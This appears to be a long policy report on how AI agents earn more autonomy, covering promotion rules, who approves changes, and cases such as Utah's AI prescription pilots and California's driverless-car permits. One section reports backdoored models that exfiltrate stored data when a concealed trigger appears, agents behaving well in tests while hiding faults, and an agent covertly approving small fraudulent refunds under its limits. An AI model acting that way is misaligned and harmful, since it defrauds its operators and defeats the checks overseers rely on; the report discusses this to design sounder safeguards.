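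A buyer also has to confirm that the compensating control exists. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, safety depends more on permissions, well-placed checkpoints and ways to repair mistakes. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they reviewed, 40 clearly showed tool access, but only six showed checkpoint placement and two showed recovery. Developers may have controls they don't publish, but a buyer can't rely on an undisclosed checkpoint to offset the risk of a longer run.

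### A fault behind all the evidence

The most serious objection to separate limits is that the same model produces the evidence for all four. If it has bad aims or a hidden fault, it might behave well in every test and later fail under every limit. The same problem could make every kind of evidence misleading and affect every copy of the model. Evaluation awareness could cause this even if no one has tampered with the model.

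Suppose each of four tests has a 5% chance of passing an agent that should fail. If the tests were independent, all four would pass such an agent about six times in a million. But an agent with a fault that none of the tests triggers will pass all four every time. If the manager starts out thinking there is a 2% chance of such a fault, the estimate should still be about 2% after 10,000 clean cases, because an agent with the fault and one without it would produce the same record.

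*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three such models, trained to respond to a concealed trigger. When the trigger appeared, they sent out stored data more than 94% of the time, yet their scores on an ordinary benchmark fell by less than 1%. This shows that such a fault can be hidden, but not that it is common.

The same experiment supports the main reply to the objection, which is that limits enforced outside the model hold whatever its aims are. The theft worked only because the agent could both read stored data and send requests to an outside address, and an owner can remove either ability. The manager can find the worst case by setting the chance of harm in the accumulation formula to 1. Even if every refund is fraudulent, the agent can pay out no more than $5,000 in the four working hours between checks.

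This reply depends on the checks noticing the fraud. An agent with bad aims could approve ten false $50 claims a day from accomplices and make them look ordinary. That would cost $125,000 over 250 working days without breaking any limit. Planting errors tests how well the supervisor finds plausible mistakes, but may reveal little about how well it finds deliberate concealment. Enforcement of the limits can also fail, as it did when test systems that should have been isolated had internet access. A cap on money also doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing information, which can't be undone.

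Each time the retailer loosens a limit, the protection also shrinks. If it raises the ceiling to $200 and the volume to 2,000 refunds a day, then moves to weekly checks, the most the agent can pay out before anyone checks rises from $5,000 to $2 million. The retailer should approve that combination only if it could survive the loss, or if a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model would stop the payments much sooner.

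## Who approves a change, and when it is reversed

The service manager shouldn't decide whether the retailer could survive that loss, because the manager is asking for the change and will get the credit if it works. The retailer should also write down in advance what evidence would justify loosening the agent's limit or reversing that change.

### A promotion rule, step by step

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, object that published scales describe levels of autonomy without specifying how an agent moves between them. Under their own rule, an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. It begins by only observing, then drafts work that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone while a person handles exceptions. It needs only a person's authorisation to leave the observing stage. For each later promotion, the software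 divides the agent's outputs into consecutive windows of equal size and applies these steps:

1. It calculates the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in the latest window that a person had to correct.
2. The rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier.
3. The rate must be no higher than a fixed ceiling.
4. If the owner has a validated automatic quality score, a set share of the outputs must reach a minimum score.
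5. A person must authorise the promotion, and the system records who did.

The software automatically demotes the agent when the correction rate exceeds a separate threshold or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. The agent must then pass every step again, with a new authorisation.

Suppose the retailer uses windows of 50 drafts and a ceiling of 5%.

| Window | Drafts corrected | Correction rate |
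|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12% |
| 2 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |

The agent qualifies after the fourth window because its 4% correction rate is below both the ceiling and the 12% rate three windows earlier. But with only two corrections in 50 drafts, the upper bound on the true rate is about 12%, so the true rate may not have improved. The retailer would need a window of 124 drafts with no more than two corrections to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

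Small windows also make promotion partly a matter of luck. An agent stuck at a true correction rate of 8% has a 19% chance of passing any one check, and a 46% chance of passing at least once by the end of the sixth window. A much better agent, with a steady rate of 2%, passes a given check only 34% of the time, because it has little room to improve. An agent that never needs correcting can't pass, because its rate can't fall below zero. The retailer would do better to drop the improvement test and use longer windows.

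The correction rate is also a poor measure of harm, because changing a greeting counts as much as stopping a $200 overpayment. A low correction rate, like a high agreement rate, may also come from careless clerks. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend occasionally planting errors, but their formula doesn't include how many the clerks catch. The retailer could include this by refusing any promotion unless the clerks caught all 59 planted errors over the same period.

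Both authors work for the company Pheo. Their pilot was small, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and an AI judge scored the answers. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topic of the requests changed, and a different way of generating answers restored it. The pilot did not test the promotion rule, and the paper sets no window size or ceiling.

### Gates that don't rely on a reviewer

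In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) of Intel propose basing the gates for coding agents on independent checks of the agent's work, such as running the edited program.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with approval | A record of which edits took effect, and a report of how much work went unchecked |
| L2 | Hand back edits without approval of each step | Every claim of completion verified or flagged; no leaked credentials |
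| L3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | At least 95% of completion claims verified; a trace of every file passed between sessions |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code unattended | Tests that confirm the result; a signed record for each product; automatic withdrawal if results worsen |

Ordinary work falls far short of these targets in the researchers' data. In 45 sessions by one developer, an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended with no independent check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing, and 186 of them had no check between the edit and the claim. This means 42% of the claims were verified, against a target of 95%. The prototype also detects only that a check ran, so it counts a failed test as proof. Khan and Kumar K S plan to fix this, but they haven't tested the gates.

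These gates avoid the problem of tired reviewers, but only where a machine can check the work. Software can use the warehouse scan to test the refund agent's claim that a parcel has come back. The retailer also needs attentive clerks, because a scan can't show whether a customer is telling the truth about a broken kettle.

### Who should decide

The person who works with an agent every day often knows best how it behaves. Tencent lets users of its coding agent, or their employers, choose how often it must ask for approval, depending on the project's risk. But users get tired of approving things, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Users may also not know what protection they are giving up. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, reports that around 26% of consumers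 trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to redress won't apply.

The company that deploys the agent has the logs, controls the permissions and pays for many of the agent's mistakes. It also keeps the savings, while its customers bear harms such as a leaked address. Sending larger requests to people outside the team reduces this conflict of interest. The drug company MSD, for example, sorts its agents into five levels, with a quick review for the lower levels and a review by its enterprise architecture reviewers for the higher ones.

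An agent's developer can see failures across many customers and knows when the model is about to change. But it doesn't know whether one customer has left a password with broad access in an unrelated file, and it usually earns more when agents do more work. The developer is therefore better suited to setting a limit on autonomy that customers may lower than to approving a particular customer's request for more.

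An outside body has less to gain from approving a change. Feng and colleagues propose that such a body issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. They suggest that AISI, METR or a private company could do this.

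Because the certificate uses the five user roles, it would not cover volume. It would also apply to only one environment, so every shop might need its own. In the proposed test, evaluators first let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add more human help in each round until it succeeds often enough. They assign a level based on the help it needed. This measures the agent's ability, but the certificate is supposed to describe how the agent has been designed to behave, and an agent that could finish alone may still stop to ask permission.

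The company deploying the agent is the best approver for most changes, as long as the person who approves a change is not the one who requested it. Outside approval is worthwhile when a mistake could seriously hurt people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients or other drivers.

### What financial and cross-sector authorities ask

The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) leaves approval to firms. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, covers companies that develop or deploy agents in financial services. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built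 the agent. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and wants to avoid "detailed and prescriptive rules". A bank therefore chooses its own error rate, spending limit and length of trial.

The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned and published in July, adopts Feng and colleagues' five user roles. Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls on valuable or consequential ones. He recommends that the FCA set minimum conditions for agents acting on behalf of consumers, including a verifiable mandate that states the agent's scope, its limits and how the consumer can revoke it. He would let the FCA's own supervisory agents prepare actions for a person to approve, but not act while a person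 merely observes.

Mills is less careful about time. He cites METR's time horizons as a reason agents can act for longer before a person needs to take control, although METR says the horizons don't measure that.

Approval may also depend on who would pay for a mistake. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the review, explains that a company is likely to demand human confirmation at every step if it cannot allocate responsibility for losses caused by another company's agent. An agent with an excellent record could therefore stay tightly restricted until the companies involved agree on who is liable.

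The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives more practical guidance for all sectors. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and release agents gradually. It sets no numerical thresholds for any of these.

One of its case studies shows how a company can fill the gap. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't work on the remaining 10%. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks.

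Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the automated group because it considers them fully reversible. That seems optimistic. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but can't take back the files the impostor has read. Two weeks is also a long time for such an error to go undetected.

The European Union has the most specific rules, though they cover trading algorithms and not AI agents in general. Before an investment firm deploys an algorithm, Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires it to set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions held, and the number of trading venues used. Other articles require a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update, and require the firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

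| Authority | What the firm must or should limit | Who sets the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| UK FCA | Whatever its own assessment of autonomy and risk calls for | The firm |
| Singapore's IMDA (guidance) | Tools, autonomy and area of impact | The firm |
| EU, for trading algorithms | Instruments, orders, positions and venues | The firm, except that real-time alerts must come within five seconds |

None of the three specifies how many clean cases a firm needs before it loosens a limit. This is partly reasonable, because a loss that a large bank could tolerate might ruin a small broker. But a firm that sets its own threshold can choose one that its agent already meets. Regulators could make this harder, without choosing the number themselves, by requiring firms to record the threshold and their reasons for it before the trial begins.

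### Reversing a change

A manager should need less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it, because waiting for certainty usually costs more than a false alarm. Suppose a fault in the refund agent would cost $10,000 a week, and having clerks approve the refunds instead would cost $1,000 a week. Restoring the clerks' approval is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, even though the manager wanted 95% confidence before removing it. Tightening also produces better evidence, because clerks check every case again.

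The retailer's existing trigger is three or more wrong refunds in any 100 refunds above $50. If the agent's true error rate has risen to 5%, a batch of 100 will set off the trigger 88% of the time. An agent with a 0.5% error rate, half the tolerable rate, will set it off in about 1.4% of batches.

People learn to ignore a trigger that is too sensitive. In the example with windows of 50 drafts, suppose the agent loses its permission whenever its correction rate exceeds the 5% ceiling for promotion. An agent with a steady rate of 4% would be demoted by chance in about a third of windows. With a demotion threshold of 10%, that would happen in only 1.4% of windows. The threshold for demotion should therefore be somewhat higher than the ceiling for promotion.

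Several other events should trigger a reversal before anyone has counted an error:

- The agent attempts a forbidden action, even if a technical block stops it.
- The checks weaken. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A clerk who starts approving every draft within two seconds has probably stopped reading them.
- Nobody is available to approve. IMDA recommends that software refuse an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it.
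- The model, instructions, tools or environment change, or customers' requests do, as in a product recall.
- The permission expires. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, gives its payroll agent a new authorisation each month, with a ceiling on the total transfer. If the human resources director does nothing, the agent can't pay anyone the following month.

How fast a reversal must happen depends on how fast the harm grows. Software should stop runaway payments within seconds, because people may react too slowly, as they did at Knight Capital. A supervisor can deal with a slow rise in errors the same day. Anyone who monitors the agent should be able to tighten a limit without asking the person who approved it, but only the approver should be able to loosen it again.

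A reversal should return the agent to the last setting the evidence still supports. That may mean tightening only one limit, as when Waymo paused its driverless cars' freeway rides but kept them running on city streets. If nobody knows what caused the fault, or if it could affect everything the agent does, the manager should stop the agent completely. Regulators sometimes reserve the power to stop an agent, as Utah did with its pilot of AI prescription renewals.

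### Whether a record survives an update

Under the retailer's request, the $200 ceiling would lapse if anyone changed the underlying model. That is the safest rule, but developers release new models every few months, so the agent might never keep a permission long enough to use it. IMDA advises companies to define which changes trigger a review and to sort them by type, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. Feng and colleagues would likewise let a developer renew a certificate more quickly after a minor update.

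The manager can measure how much of the old record still applies by giving both versions the same complaints. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the old error rate plus the disagreement rate. For a shop with 1,250 clean refunds, the upper bound on the old version's error rate is 0.24%. To keep the total below 1%, the disagreement rate must be below 0.76%. Showing this takes 393 replayed complaints with no disagreements. That is more than the 299 clean cases a new agent would need, but a computer can compare the decisions overnight. A clerk has to check only the disagreements, which count against the new version only where its decision was wrong.

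The combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence, provided the replay tools behave like the live ones. The retailer should also repeat the tests of refusal and blocked tasks, because two versions may handle ordinary complaints the same way but behave differently when a payment fails.

Some agents change without an official update. Weber and Taneja's agent stores each human correction and consults it in later work, so by the fourth window it isn't quite the same agent that made the drafts in the first. The corrections probably make it better, but a manager who combines all four windows is mixing the records of slightly different agents. Mills raises the same concern about models that keep learning after deployment, which are harder to test and audit.

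The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve updates to AI in medical devices before manufacturers make them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

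The retailer's plan could allow a newer version of the same model if it passes the 393-complaint comparison and the tests of refusal and blocked tasks. For the following week, every refund above $50 would need a clerk's approval. If the new version fails, the old one would stay in service. A new tool or a move to the Canadian shop would need a separate request.

This approach suits a tumour-measuring device better than it suits a general-purpose agent, because the device's manufacturer can specify what will change and how to measure it, while a new language model may behave differently in ways that nobody thought to list. The plan also works only if the retailer controls when to update. The retailer's contract with the developer should therefore fix the model version and guarantee enough notice to finish the tests before the old version is withdrawn.

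## How Utah staged AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions, and physicians check less of its work as its record grows. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

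### The signed terms

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although the agreement is still headed "Draft", the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. Physicians review its renewals in three phases:

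1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

| Limit | Doctronic's terms | When it loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of action | Renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 listed drugs; no new prescriptions, changed doses or controlled substances | Only by written amendment |
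| Volume | A limited number of refills per drug before the patient must see a clinician; no cap on patients or total renewals | No cap to loosen |
| Time unsupervised | Review before issue, then after issue, then monthly samples | After 250 patients and again after 1,250 |
| Environment | Utah residents and Utah-licensed pharmacists, for 12 months | One extension of up to 12 months |

The phases therefore loosen only the time unsupervised. Phase three has the same rule whether the system renews 50 prescriptions a month or 50,000.

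If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of those renewals are dangerous, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. A patient with a 30-day supply may also have finished it before the monthly review.

### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Some press reports describe a stricter first phase than the signed agreement, which requires physician review for 250 patients in total. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives a similar account. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, matches the agreement.

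The difference matters because the agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. A per-class rule would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, while 250 patients spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug. If five of those patients took blood thinners and the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for blood thinners would still be 45%.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

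In phase one, Doctronic must report the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed.

The agreement doesn't set a threshold for any of these, and it has no automatic trigger for returning to the previous phase. The state may end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it hasn't committed to doing so at any particular error rate.

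Doctronic's proposal cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by both of the company's founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months, so the study justified little more than starting a trial with full review.

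### What Legion's thresholds show

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health does set pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI may renew only non-controlled psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants. It cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

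The AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which the physicians review before prescriptions are issued. It must then reach more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which they review after prescriptions are issued. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

The first gate allows at most four disagreements, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6% on the true disagreement rate. The second allows at most nine, for an upper bound of about 1.6%. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass, assuming requests are independent.

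| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.001% |

A system with a 3% disagreement rate would pass the first gate about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then patients would have received about 30 prescriptions that a physician disputes. The state could reduce that number by halting phase two at the tenth disagreement, which would make passing impossible. At a 3% rate, the tenth would come after about 330 requests on average.

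Careless reviewers would also make the gates easier to pass. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and physicians notice half of its errors, the disagreement rate would be 1%, and the system would pass both gates about 41% of the time.

Even so, Legion's terms are a clear improvement on Doctronic's, because they fix the pass marks before the trial begins.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report its figures. The right-hand column below scales them to 1,000 requests, many more than phase one was designed to cover.

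| Outcome | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed that this was necessary | 69% of those cases | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI too cautious | 31% of those cases | 87 |

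Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, about five of which would have convinced neither physician. The upper bound on the rate of such renewals would be about 5.8%. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients came back for second and third prescriptions, so the requests weren't all independent.

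The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because a second physician examined only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, and had questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute, and both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

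In the other 9% of cases, however, the first physician objected because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and not necessarily because the renewal was dangerous. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is a fair standard for a system that does a physician's job.

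If two physicians agree on only about 91% of renewals, even an excellent system could fail the 98% threshold in Legion's gates. Doctronic's system would have failed it on either measure, at 91% or 97%. Legion's shorter list of drugs may produce fewer disputes, but the state should still specify whether one physician's objection is enough to count as a disagreement or a second physician must also object.

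Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Independent reviewers would remove the conflict of interest, but they could miss the same errors if they saw only what the AI had collected. The published rates measure how often renewals seemed appropriate given that information. If the AI fails to discover that a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, the system and the reviewer may both approve the drug. Detecting such errors would require interviewing a random sample of patients again, or obtaining their full medical records, and then tracking their outcomes.

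### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately pending further discussion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

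The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It also says that medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but gives no figure for this.

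The state's answer is persuasive about phase one, but the board was mainly worried about renewals without a physician, and neither full review in phase one nor the safety record shows that those would be safe. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. But a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached a patient, so these results reflect the AI and a physician working together.

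Other organisations sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork. In June the American College of Physicians opposed autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. An agreement rate doesn't address that objection, because it leaves out anything both the AI and the reviewer missed.

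The state's AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group. The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months in. Either Doctronic hadn't yet reached the 250 patients the agreement required, or the state had kept full review in place after it did.

The plan for phase two is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will review a 10% sample of cases, but the agreement requires review of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient had one renewal and reviewers found no errors, reviewing all 1,000 would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate, while reviewing 100 would give about 3%.

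### Tightening the terms during the pilot

On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed several changes to the agreement. None altered the three phases or their patient counts.

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would come off the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would need current laboratory results and a physician's visit at around day 90.
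- The system could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids on its own.
- Doctronic would delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for medical malpractice. Its cap on damages, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, would not apply to renewals in the pilot.

In slides to the board, the state later listed improvements to the pilot, including the removal of one drug, clearer rules for certain others and updated liability terms. Tightening the scope for particular drugs is sensible because few patients are on each one, and it lets lower-risk renewals continue.

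The memo's advice on medical records is weaker. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent laboratory results, blood pressure or most new diagnoses. The office considered requiring either the full medical record or a free telehealth appointment for renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and note why patients decline, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

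The office justified the softer rule by arguing that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record mattered most. Yet in the same memo, the office asks for laboratory results before patients can keep receiving blood thinners, and for a blood test with the diuretic chlorthalidone. A better compromise would be to require the full record or an appointment only for those drugs.

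Doctronic also hopes to widen the system's scope. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found 31% of its escalations too cautious. The state welcomed the caution in its data sheet and wrote of such a change, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". A system tuned to approve more would make different decisions from the one physicians reviewed in phase one, so Doctronic should test it again on the borderline cases it used to escalate. Pavelle also hopes to add injectable drugs. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, warned of such "scope creep", according to TechTarget, because later changes to an accepted tool may get less scrutiny than its first adoption.

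### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI from a different company, Nolla Health, to start treatments. The one-year pilot lets the system write initial prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

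Writing a first prescription gives an AI a wider scope than renewing one, because the AI has to diagnose the patient and choose a drug. Utah offset this by restricting the pilot to one condition and to treatments applied to the skin, which generally put less drug into the body than tablets do.

Doctronic's results are almost no evidence for this step because they come from another company's system, doing a different task with different drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is instead based on Nolla's proposal and safety protocol, and Nolla may not use the waiver for anything outside them.

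Nolla's contract is stricter than Doctronic's original one in two ways. Nolla may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its AI's outputs, and it must submit its user terms to the state before launch. Under the agreement, outside auditors vetted by the state will also receive anonymised data and validate the results. Doctronic's pilot ran for months before the state began an independent evaluation.

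The acne pilot is one of several. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also lists prescription renewals and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state used its slides to ask the medical board for help assessing about 40 more proposals. With that many under review, a standard set of pass marks would save the state from negotiating the required evidence separately with each company.

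## How transport regulators staged driverless cars and drones

Regulators of driverless cars have mostly loosened limits on the environment in which the cars operate, whereas Utah's agreements mostly loosened how closely physicians check an AI's work. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of written conditions under which it may drive itself. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines the domain as the conditions a system is specifically designed for, such as weather, time of day and type of road.

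One domain might be surface streets in San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, except in heavy rain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must certify that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside the domain and explain what the vehicles will do if conditions change during a trip. The domain doesn't limit volume, because it is the same for one car as for 5,000.

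### California's three permits

A manufacturer first tests with a driver behind the wheel and then without one. It can then apply for deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. The table gives the DMV's requirements for driverless vehicles.

| Permit | Miles required first: cars | Miles required first: trucks over 10,000 pounds | Regular reports |
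|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None, but tests under controlled conditions | The same | Monthly: miles, hard braking, and failures that made the driver take over |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | Monthly: miles, hard braking, and vehicles stuck in a traffic lane |
| Deployment | A further 50,000 without a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | Quarterly: miles and stuck vehicles |

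Companies must also report crashes at every stage, but the deployment rules do not require ongoing reports of hard braking. The DMV therefore gets less frequent and less detailed data just as the number of cars is likely to grow.

No other state requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a car drives the required 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, the upper bound on the rate of that failure is about one in 16,700 miles. For a truck that drives the required 500,000 miles without one, it is about one in 167,000. The 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation are 5,500 times the car requirement. The rules also don't require the test miles to be free of failures. They ensure that a company has some experience of its proposed domain, but provide little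 evidence about rare harm.

Most of the argument for safety therefore has to come from the safety case, which every applicant must describe. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. It covers 14 subjects, including testing, remote assistance, cybersecurity and what the vehicle does after a crash, though four apply only when there is no driver. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has wide discretion to decide whether a safety case is good enough.

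Once a company has a driverless permit, it must apply again before it changes any of these:

- the level of automation
- the type of road
- the geographic area
- the days or hours of operation
- the weather or other conditions in which the vehicle may not drive
- the make or model of vehicle
- the top speed, if the increase is more than 15 miles per hour

Each application needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. The speed rule is fairly loose. A company could raise its cars' speed from 30 to 45 miles per hour without applying, although a car would then hit an obstacle with 2.25 times the energy.

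The list includes neither fleet size nor new versions of the driving software. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the power to reduce a fleet after a problem as one of the DMV's new enforcement tools. But a company with a deployment permit doesn't have to justify going from 100 cars to 1,000. For aircraft, by contrast, ETOPS required a lower rate of engine failure as exposure grew.

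### Cruise's expansion in San Francisco

The history of Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, shows why that omission matters. Cruise first offered free rides under a pilot programme, in which the CPUC gave it the first permit to carry passengers without a driver. The commission then phased in permission to charge fares in three steps.

| Date | What Cruise could charge for | Hours | Area | Top speed |
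|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Rides with a safety driver | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Some San Francisco streets | 30 mph |
| June 2022 | Driverless rides, in up to 30 cars | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Selected streets outside the dense downtown core | 30 mph |
| August 2023 | Driverless rides, with no cap on cars | All hours | All of San Francisco | 35 mph |

The first step also excluded heavy rain and fog, according to Insurance Journal (2022). For the second step, the CPUC added heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow to the exclusions. When Cruise applied for the third step, it asked for more hours, a larger area and a higher speed, but not for permission to drive in worse weather.

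The evidence for the June 2022 step was mainly documents. Cruise needed a DMV deployment permit, a statement that at least one representative car had operated on California roads for 30 days, and a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders would find the right car and contact the company. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) acknowledged that there was too little data to weigh the cars' risks against their benefits. It also required Cruise to submit a new plan before changing its hours, area, road types, speed or weather conditions, but again not its fleet size.

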